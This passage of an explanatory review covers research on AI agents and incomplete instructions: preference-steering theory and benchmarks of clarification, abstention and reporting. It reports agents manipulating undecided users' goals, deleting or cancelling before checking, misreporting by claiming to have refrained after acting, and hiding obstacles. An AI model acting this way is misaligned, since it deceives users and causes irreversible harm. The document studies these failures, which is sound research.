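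A language model built the trees by listing the requirements that an existing story, article or drawing met, then making them gradually vaguer. The researchers used 500 works of each kind for training and 100 for testing, and each conversation had five turns. The table shows the share of requirements that users discovered with versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It leaves out requirements that were discovered with every model tested or with none.

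| Version of Qwen3-8B | Creative writing | Technical writing | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.2% | 40.7% | 47.0% |
| Original, with a prompt to help users discover their intent | 39.0% | 41.3% | 47.0% |
| After all stages of training | 45.2% | 48.2% | 48.7% |

In creative writing, the trained model also produced 32% less text than the prompted one. In technical writing, training a second small model, Llama-3.1-8B, left the share of requirements discovered unchanged but reduced the amount of text by 11%. Assistants that mostly asked clarifying questions did badly because the simulated users couldn't answer them, partly because of how the researchers designed those users.

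A study with 75 people gave weaker support. Each person wrote a story, poem or essay with one of three assistants. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the prompted one. If the groups were equal in size, the difference between the trained and original models was one person. However, participants rated the trained model higher early in the conversation.

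Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, measure whether an assistant can identify a task that the user at first describes only vaguely. The hidden state consists of a correct task that never changes and an "intent state" that records how much of that task the user has revealed or refined. The assistant sees only the conversation. After each turn, it separately ranks 15 candidate tasks. It succeeds if the correct task is ranked first when it stops talking and commits to the work. In one shopping task, the user begins with "I need something to keep him busy", and the correct answer is a particular toy excavator.

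When the opening requests were vaguest, 14 models succeeded on average in 22% of shopping tasks, 28% of professional tasks and 32% of computer tasks. Random guessing would succeed in 7%. GPT-5.4 committed after only one or two turns on average. The researchers turned reasoning off or set it as low as possible, and stronger models have since appeared, so current assistants may do better.

Dai and colleagues also had 50 people take the assistant's role for five products, with more specific opening requests. These participants identified the right product 48.0% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the best model and about 25% for the median model. Their lead over the best model is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it could be due to chance. But when the models guessed from the participants' conversations, their median success rate rose to 49.5%. This suggests that the participants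 did better because they asked better questions, not because they interpreted the answers better.

Reinforcement learning also raised a small model's success rate on vague shopping requests from 15.2% to 23.6%. It reduced the share of conversations in which the model was confident but wrong from 53.0% to 18.8%.

Both projects still have a fixed target, so the assistant can be scored against it. If someone hasn't decided how to keep a child busy, there is no basis for counting one toy excavator as right and a similar toy from the same search results as wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model discovery rather than construction, so the assistant can only bring up things the user was already disposed to want. A model can shape what real users want, so it could earn the same reward by talking them into specific requirements.

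### The incentive to steer

Suppose the user will end up with either an easy goal, for which the agent can achieve a value of 10, or a hard one, for which it can achieve 6. If the two are equally likely, the agent's expected value is 8. If it can steer the user so that the easy goal has probability 0.9, its expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. An instruction to "maximise the user's final goal" does not forbid this steering. The agent would even accept a loss of up to 1.6 elsewhere to achieve it.

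On the shared drive, the best payoff under θ1 is 10, from deleting everything, and the best under θ2 is 6, from keeping the files. If the user already has one of these objectives, the agent gains nothing by obtaining a false answer, because talking a user with θ2 into approving the deletion would give it a payoff of −10. But if the user hasn't decided, the agent could stress how full the disk is and never mention the manuscript. The user might then sincerely come to want the files gone.

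The comparison between 10 and 6 may also be arbitrary. If the agent can't influence θ, adding 10 to every payoff under the hard goal doesn't change which action has the highest expected payoff. If it can influence θ, the same change makes the hard goal worth 16, and the agent steers the user towards that goal instead, so the choice of scale determines what the user ends up wanting.

The delayed specification game excludes all this by assuming that the agent can't change the weights D gives to the objectives. If it could, a path could score higher just by making easily satisfied objectives more likely. The game's argument for keeping options open would then also support influencing the user.

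A similar incentive can arise when an assistant handles many requests. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant whose reward depends on its current instructions and adds up over time. Such an assistant has a reason to persuade the user to give it instructions that are easier to satisfy.

### Which preferences should count?

If the agent can change what the user wants, its designers have to decide which of the user's preferences it should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem by making θ part of the state, so each action can change both the world and the user's reward function.

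Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for judging an AI's actions. In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially objects, and the first exposure is worth −100 to him, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, to whom each further exposure is worth 100. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek dreams of becoming a poet but would hate a poet's life if he had it.

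| Standard | Preferences used to judge each step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Those the user has at that step | The AI converts Bob, because the later gains outweigh his first objection |
| Final | Those the user has at the end | The AI converts Bob even if it has only one step, because his objection no longer counts |
| Initial | Those the user had at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps him one. It also pushes Derek into a life he hates |
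| Natural | Those the user would have had without the AI | The AI can't help the user develop beyond that, and still pushes Derek |
| Constrained | Present ones, but the AI must leave their development unchanged | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Short-sighted | Present ones, looking only one step ahead | The AI offers clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later |
| Privileged | One set that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it, and the AI may still push the user away from it |
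| Unanimous | Every set the user could come to have must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

Changing how far ahead the AI plans doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a class of cases with two possible reward functions, that an AI judged by present preferences will influence the user if it plans far enough ahead and doing so would make the user more satisfied in the long run. An AI that plans only a very short way ahead won't manipulate the user slowly, but it will also miss delayed harm, such as the harm from clickbait.

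They also argue that training recommender systems to maximise engagement resembles the present standard, and that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles the final standard. People rate a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

The eight standards don't fully cover a user who hasn't formed a goal. In this model, a person has a complete reward function at every moment, even if it later changes. The agent can't use the initial standard to decide what to do about the raw data if the user had no initial view on it.

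The mathematics also can't show whether an influence is good. Suppose the AI instead coaxed Bob through piano practice that he disliked at first and later loved. The payoffs would be the same, but many people would call this good teaching. To tell the two cases apart, a designer needs information that the payoffs don't contain, such as how the change came about.

### Is there a utility function to find?

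A more general criticism, made by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, is that people construct preferences from reasons and values rather than having a utility function for the agent to discover. In their proposed model, a person first evaluates the options using several separate concepts, then weighs those judgements against one another as far as possible, and then decides. Sometimes the weighing fails because the options are incomparable, and Benavoli and colleagues showed that forcing an answer in such cases can mislead the agent.

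The reasons behind a preference show how it extends to new cases. Suppose the user wants to keep the raw data so that other researchers can check the paper. The agent needs to know that reason to tell whether the preference also covers the analysis scripts.

Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that no fixed formal statement of values can keep a highly autonomous AI aligned. The argument combines three problems. Facts about what people choose don't settle what they ought to choose. Some values, such as liberty and equality, have no common measure. And an AI can change the world so much that the terms of its specification no longer fit. For example, if an assistant required to obtain users' consent builds an emotional bond with them, they may approve things they would otherwise have refused. The rule doesn't distinguish that consent from any other.

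Spizzirri also applies this criticism to assistance games. An agent in such a game keeps revising its beliefs about θ, but it usually can't revise its list of possible objectives or the assumption that one of them is correct. The argument is weaker for small tasks. To clear out a drive, the agent needs to know what the research group wants, but rarely has to settle what the group ought to value. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor, and does not claim to have proved that a solution is impossible.

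Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also defend reward functions for narrow tasks. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they will usually trade price against quality, or time against comfort. A fixed θ can then be a good approximation even if the user works out some of those trade-offs along the way. Kim and colleagues found a real preference reversal in only 4 of their 75 conversations, which suggests that goals mostly become more specific during a short writing task. But counting reversals can miss steering, because a user whom the assistant gently leads to a new goal may never reverse a preference.

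The approximation is least reliable for assistants that work with the same person for years. Kanwal and Tran therefore propose making a system's safeguards stricter as its influence on people grows.

### Telling help from steering

An agent can't help an undecided user without having some influence. Even a neutral list of options draws attention to some possibilities and away from others. Kanwal and Tran propose five limits on that influence, though they have not tested them:

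- The agent should not create lasting conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals and deeper values.
- The person should endorse the result in retrospect.
- The agent should not shift the person's preferences too far or too fast, compared with some baseline.
- It should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should preserve the person's ability to choose.

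None of these is enough alone. In the steering example, a rule that the agent may change the probability of either goal by at most 0.1 would cut the agent's expected value from 9.6 to 8.4. But it could also stop the agent from showing the user the manuscript, if that would change the user's mind completely. The accuracy rule forbids calling the raw data worthless, but it might allow the agent to mention only the full disk. Retrospective endorsement has the same weakness as the final standard, since a successfully steered user will endorse the result.

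Endorsement is more convincing if the user also agreed to the influence beforehand. The agent could ask, "Would you like me to go through what each choice would mean for the group's papers?" Carroll and colleagues describe a harder case. Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, and then she asks for fast food. Her earlier instruction covers this request but doesn't settle whether she may now change her mind, so the assistant would also need to ask at the start how she could cancel the rule.

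Designers can also reduce what the agent gains by steering. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest an agent that ranks outcomes under the same sequence of instructions but has no preference between sequences. It would try to do well at whichever goal the user chose, easy or hard, but would have no preference about the choice. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build such agents at scale. Even an agent that gains nothing from steering could do it by accident.

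A simpler approach is to score the agent by its regret under the goal the user eventually forms, which is how far it falls short of the best result that was possible at the start. If the best possible scores are 10 on the easy goal and 6 on the hard one, achieving either gives zero regret, so the agent has no reason to favour the easy goal. But if it has already deleted the files, its regret is 0 if the user turns out not to need them and 16 if the user does. With equal chances, its expected regret is 8, which it can reduce to 1.6 by steering the user until there is a 0.9 probability that they won't need the files. An agent that has made an irreversible mistake therefore has a strong incentive to convince the user that it wasn't a mistake. If the agent has archived the files instead, it can still do nearly as well under either goal as was possible at the start, so it gains little by steering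 the user.

On the shared drive, a helpful agent could archive the files and then show the user several possible results: an empty drive, a drive with only the raw data, and a drive with everything except the temporary files. For each, it would state how much space the user would gain, which papers use the files to be removed, and whether anyone could restore those files later. It would include options that are more work for the agent, invite the user to suggest others, and wait a day before asking for confirmation to delete anything.

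The choice of alternatives also matters. Some participants in Kim and colleagues' study found the trained model's options "overwhelming" and "a bit standardised". Three versions of the same idea give the user little chance to discover a different one, even if the assistant describes each accurately.

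## How well do current AI agents handle incomplete instructions?

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how their models should behave, including when instructions are incomplete. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to consider the intention behind a request as well as its wording, and to ask when a wrong assumption would do too much damage. Since September 2025, it has also told agents to stay within an agreed *scope of autonomy*, which covers which sub-goals an agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it needs approval.

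Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude tells the model to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to ask about genuine ambiguity. On a long task, waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to send a question and keep working, or to make choices that are clear and reversible. The constitution says the best time to pause for confirmation is usually just before a destructive action.

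This advice is consistent with the earlier results on the stakes and timing of questions. Neither document contains numerical thresholds, so the model has to judge each case.

### How often do agents stop in real use?

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions with its models, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, Claude Code paused for clarification more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on simple ones. Of its stops, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 21% were to get diagnostic information, and 13% were to ask about a vague request.

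Users also interrupted the agent, in about 5% of turns for new users and about 9% for experienced users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also let it work for longer without approving each step. They seem to have switched from approving actions to watching for problems. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context. In many of those cases, the user had presumably noticed a gap that the agent hadn't asked about.

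Anthropic also found that Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better models and more practised users could both have contributed. Researchers can't tell from usage logs how often the agent guessed wrong without anyone noticing, so they build tests with known gaps in the instructions.

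### Requirements the user doesn't know about

The earlier example of the shop owner whose customers would pay twice comes from TiGanEval, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues released in October 2026. It has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five requirements that an agent can discover from the project's code, records or test runs. The first instruction covers none of the five in 39% of tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%. The agent may ask questions, but the simulated user doesn't know the missing requirements either.

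Liu and colleagues compared three conditions:

- *Literal:* the agent gets the incomplete instruction and a prompt to treat it as the complete specification.
- *Partial:* the agent gets the same instruction and a prompt to treat it as evidence, inspect the project, run experiments and ask when necessary.
- *Full:* the agent gets the second prompt and an instruction that states all the requirements.

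A task counts as a success only if the work meets all five requirements. In the first two conditions, the agent can submit up to four times. After each failed submission, the user sees one consequence of the failure, such as a customer charged twice, and writes a new instruction. The table shows success rates for the eight frontier models.

| Model | Literal, first submission | Partial, first submission | Partial, within four | Full, one submission |
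|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 1.6% | 4.7% | 28.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0% | 3.1% | 23.4% | 60.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 81.3% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 6.3% | 18.8% | 45.3% | 82.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8% | 25.0% | 60.9% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4% | 10.9% | 31.3% | 78.1% |

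On the first submission, success rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with the full one. The drop looks larger because a submission counts as successful only if it meets every requirement. The share of requirements met fell by 23 to 43 points, and Kimi-K3 still met 69% of them, compared with 92% under the full instruction. Four other, smaller open models rarely succeeded even with full instructions, so their results are of little use for measuring the effect of missing information.

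Agents prompted to treat the instruction as evidence met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements on their first submission than agents that took it literally.

Feedback mostly helped agents fix the problem the user had just reported. Agents fixed 37% to 59% of reported requirements by the next submission, depending on the model, but no model fixed more than 18% of the remaining requirements before the user mentioned them. Across the eight models, 40% of reported requirements were still unmet two submissions later, though the same models met 84% of these when the full instruction stated them. When the user reports a consequence of a rule, the agent often fixes that one case without finding the rule.

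Research tasks were harder than software tasks. In software, breaking a hidden requirement often produces an error when the agent runs the program. But an experiment with the wrong control group runs without errors, and the agent has to learn from the project's records which control group it should have used.

Liu and colleagues also tested a plan mode, in which three of the agents wrote a plan before starting work. It didn't raise any model's success rate. The share of requirements met fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. For GPT-5.6-Luna, that share appeared to rise from 41.6% to 45.9%, but it averaged 44.7% over three repeated runs without plan mode, so most of the gain may be noise. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out a plan that covered only part of the task.

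The researchers examined 100 failed runs from the partial condition, covering all twelve models, and classified each by its main cause. The right-hand column shows what each cause would look like in the shared drive example.

| Main cause of failure | Share | What it would look like on the shared drive |
|---|---|---|
| Made up a rule although the project documented one | 25% | The group's notes define "old", but the agent decides on six months |
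| Ran a test that exposed the problem, then never fixed it | 21% | A trial run lists the raw data for deletion, and the agent changes nothing |
| Fixed the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11% | The agent restores the one dataset the user missed and leaves the others in the bin |
| Followed the user's mistaken belief against the records | 10% | The user thinks the paper is finished, but the folder shows it is under revision |
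| Never ran the decisive check | 5% | The agent never looks at which files the analysis opens |
| Broke something that had worked | 4% | A second clean-up removes files the agent had rightly kept |
| Repeated itself, ran out of context or otherwise broke down | 24% | The agent lists the same folder until it reaches its limit |

In the 72 failures in the first five rows, the agent mishandled evidence it had or could have found. Most breakdowns among small models were loops or exhausted context. Human reviewers made sure that the evidence in each task pointed to exactly one required behaviour, but the files on a real project's shared drive may suggest several.

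### Does the agent know when to ask?

TiGanEval tests whether an agent can find what the user doesn't know. HiL-Bench tests the reverse case, in which only the user has the answer. Trinh and colleagues took 150 coding tasks and 150 database tasks and removed or obscured three to five facts in each. The agent could not work out these facts from the project and needed all of them to pass. It could ask questions through a tool, which supplied a fact only if the question specifically targeted it.

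The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, and what share of the gaps the agents asked about.

| Model | Database tasks, all facts given | Agent must ask | Gaps asked about | Coding tasks, all facts given | Agent must ask | Gaps asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
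| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

The models failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely noticed gaps in the instructions and proceeded confidently on wrong assumptions. Gemini asked about more gaps in the database tasks, but only 36% of its questions there were on target. Claude sometimes noted in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted its work anyway.

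Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It received a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final reward based on the share of gaps it had covered. Its questions and its success rate both improved. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions in coding tasks, and vice versa, which suggests the skill is fairly general.

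Models do much better when the gap is obvious and a conversation is expected. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) removed information from short programming puzzles and had agents clarify them in scripted dialogues. GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing technical details, on average within one or two turns. Each request was only a few lines long, so the agent had little else to attend to, whereas in HiL-Bench it had to notice the gap in the middle of other work.

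The hard part is often deciding where to look for the missing details. In one phone task from *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The agent can find the restaurant in past bookings, but only the user knows the time and the number of guests. The benchmark has 130 such tasks across 26 apps, and the agent can read a record of 3,051 past activities.

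Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven models, carried out 91.6% of the required operations but got every detail right in only 47.7% of tasks. It asked for 44% of the details that only the user could supply, and about a third of its requests were unnecessary. In one less obvious failure, an agent booked a round trip on the dates the app had already filled in, without recognizing that the dates needed to be decided.

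Adding a separate question phase before the work began helped considerably. Claude Sonnet 5 asked for 85% of the details that only the user could provide, up from 26%, and its success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8%, but the share of its requests that were necessary fell from 60% to 43%. Plan mode in TiGanEval brought no such benefit, probably because the missing facts were in the project and the user didn't know them.

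### Is missing information worse than vague information?

The earlier trial on office tasks in LHAW suggested that vague wording does more harm than missing information, because it encourages agents to guess. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, found that missing information does more harm. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks: one complete, and six in which the goal, context or constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted each version three times in each of four *harnesses*, the software that manages a model's context and tools, making 20,160 runs.

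When an agent asked a question, nobody answered. The researchers instead estimated the effect of an answer by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the average result for the complete version of the same task.

| What was wrong with the instruction | Finished the task | Respected the constraints | Did both | Did both, if someone had answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
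| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Whether the agent gets a reply may explain the disagreement with the LHAW trial about goals. Without a reply, agents did worse when the goal was missing than when it was ambiguous. With the estimated answers, they did slightly better when it was missing, because they could recover more information by asking. The estimates assume that an answer would supply everything in the complete instruction.

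Failures are hardest to notice when the instructions leave out a constraint. The agents finished as many tasks as they did with complete instructions, but they broke an unwritten rule every time they finished. This result is partly built into the test, because an agent can't reliably obey a rule that nobody has told it. But agents rarely asked about permissions, so even with someone available to answer, the estimated rate of finishing without breaking a rule was only 3.2%. On the shared drive, a user who leaves out "except the raw data" would see a finished job and have no obvious reason to check it.

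The results also depended on the harness. Agents in NullClaw asked questions in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Luna did best with complete instructions but worst, on average, with incomplete ones, so a ranking based on complete instructions can be misleading.

### When requirements arrive during the work

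*SWE-Interact* (Raghavendra, Gunjal et al., 2026) describes the 75-task benchmark behind the Scale Labs comparison mentioned earlier. A simulated user knows all the requirements of a coding task but begins with a vague request. The user then inspects the agent's files, criticises the work and adds requirements one at a time, much like the "expert nitpicker" in the SWE-chat logs.

Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when given a complete instruction and 26.7% in conversation. For GPT-5.5, the rate dropped from 48.0% to 24.7%. The conversations also cost two to four times as much to run.

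These agents usually found out what the user wanted. By the end, their code appeared to address more than 90% of the sub-goals on average. In an audit of 287 failed runs, technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the faults, while misunderstandings and bad assumptions made up 14%. Another 12% weren't the agent's fault, because the simulated user had never mentioned a necessary requirement.

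Revealing requirements slowly accounts for only part of the drop. With a more neutral user, who revealed more at once and needed about half as many exchanges, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each solved 29.3% of the tasks. That is 4 to 7 points better than with the nitpicking user in the matching runs, but about 20 points below their results with a complete instruction.

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 109 real coding sessions, chosen from 11,260 recordings because they could be rebuilt and scored. A simulated user follows the original person's aims but speaks only when the agent's work calls for it. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 63% of runs and needed the fewest corrections, 1.38 per run (a hint counts as a fifth of an explicit correction). MiniMax-2.7 succeeded in 40% of runs and needed 2.17 corrections per run.

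Among the seven models, the more successful ones received fewer corrections (a correlation of −0.92). This is partly expected, since an agent that makes fewer mistakes gives the user less to correct. It doesn't show that the better agents make better use of the corrections they get. The sessions also favour clear goals and measurable results, because the researchers had to score them.

### Does the agent stop before doing harm?

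An agent may need to stop even when the instruction looks complete. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair, but should refuse or ask in the other because of a single change to the instruction, the tools or the environment. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25% on average.

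Of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, getting 59.5% of pairs right. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act, and held back correctly in 59.1% of those where they shouldn't. They were worst at stopping when the evidence conflicted and best when a tool was missing. The models were no more careful when an action would change something than when the user only wanted a report.

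When the reason to stop emerged during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen that reason in a tool's output. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

The information a tool displays can determine whether an agent stops. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", when one or two reservations matched the name. They varied what the search returned and recorded how often the agent went ahead. The newest models tested were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra.

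| Matching reservations and search result | 36 earlier agents, average | Three newest models, range |
|---|---|---|
| One match, shown | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two matches, only the first shown | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two matches, the first shown with a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two matches, the first shown with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two matches, both shown | 20% | 0% |

The newest models always looked up the second reservation when the search results included it in their count. When nothing hinted at a second reservation, they acted as if there were only one. More reasoning also helped an older model, gpt-oss-120b, look up the second reservation, although in the earlier experiments it did little to improve agents' decisions about asking questions.

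Users can help by stating their assumptions, which gives the agent something to check. When a request included a false statement, such as that a folder was empty when the search counted one item in it, 27 of the earlier agents went ahead 28% of the time, compared with 67% without the statement. A user of the shared drive would therefore do better to write "delete the old files, nobody is using them" than "delete the old files", provided the agent can see who has opened them.

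The same problem appeared in a simulated shop. The researchers added a second customer with the same name and postcode, and the shop's search returned only the first match. When that was the wrong person, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. If the customer knew their street and gave it truthfully, requiring the search to check it before returning an account prevented this error with almost no loss in completed tasks.

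### Obstacles the agent doesn't mention

An agent that acts under uncertainty can still tell the user what it assumed. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 13 of the earlier agents, making the action reversible and giving them a tool to undo it. Agents that had held back now acted more often, but the tool did not make the agents more open with the user. Of the 12 that acted when the search counted a second record, 11 told the user about it in at most half of those runs.

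AgentAbstain reports two related failures. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it did so without telling the user that it had declined or why. In 2.6%, it went ahead and then told the user that it had refrained. This is worse because the user has no reason to undo the action.

Both rates vary widely between models. In tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, GPT-5.1 acted and then denied it in 10.1% of the runs where it should have held back, and GPT-5.2 did so in 8.6%. Kimi K2.5 held back without telling the user in 37.6% of its runs, about twice the average.

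An agent that doesn't report an obstacle does particular harm when the user is still refining a goal, because the user bases the next instruction on what they believe has happened. Suppose the user asks the agent to clear out the shared drive but keep whatever the paper needs. The agent can't open the manuscript folder, so it can't tell which files to keep. It moves everything to the recycle bin and reports the job is done. The user now believes the agent has checked the paper and may tell it to empty the bin, which would delete the files the paper needs.

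In the earlier recycle-bin example, where one in ten users who needed the data didn't check the bin in time, the average loss from acting first was 0.625. If half of them don't check because the report omits the locked folder, the loss rises to 0.25 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 16) = 2.125. One sentence about the folder would let the user open it, name the files or postpone the deletion.

### Simulated users and replaced models

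Apart from Anthropic's usage study, none of this evidence comes from people giving instructions to the agents in the course of their own work.

| Test | Who played the user | Some of the newest models tested |
|---|---|---|
| TiGanEval | GPT-5.6-Terra | GPT-5.6-Sol, Kimi-K3 |
| HiL-Bench | Llama-3.3-70B, choosing from prepared answers | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| ClarEval | A fixed script | GPT5-Coder, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
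| iPrefBench | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Kimi K3 |
| AM-Bench | Nobody | GPT-5.6-Sol, GLM-5.3 |
| SWE-Interact | Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 |
| SWE-Together | A language model guided by real sessions | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 |
| AgentAbstain | Nobody | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Reservation and shop tests | Nobody for reservations, DeepSeek V3.2 in the shop | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol, GPT-6 astra |

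The choice of simulated user can change the results. In SWE-Interact, Opus 4.8 solved 22.7% of the tasks when Claude Opus 4.7 played the user and 30.7% when GPT-5.5 did. In SWE-Together, four people compared simulated conversations with the real ones and mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Even so, these simulated users conveyed only about 71% to 74% of the original requests.

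The tested models are also out of date. None of the tests in the table includes GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, the strongest public models in December 2026, and TiGanEval includes no Claude or Gemini model at all. Behavior can change a lot between generations. In the reservation test, all three of the newest models stopped every time the count was two, but 23 of the 36 earlier agents still went ahead in more than half of their runs.
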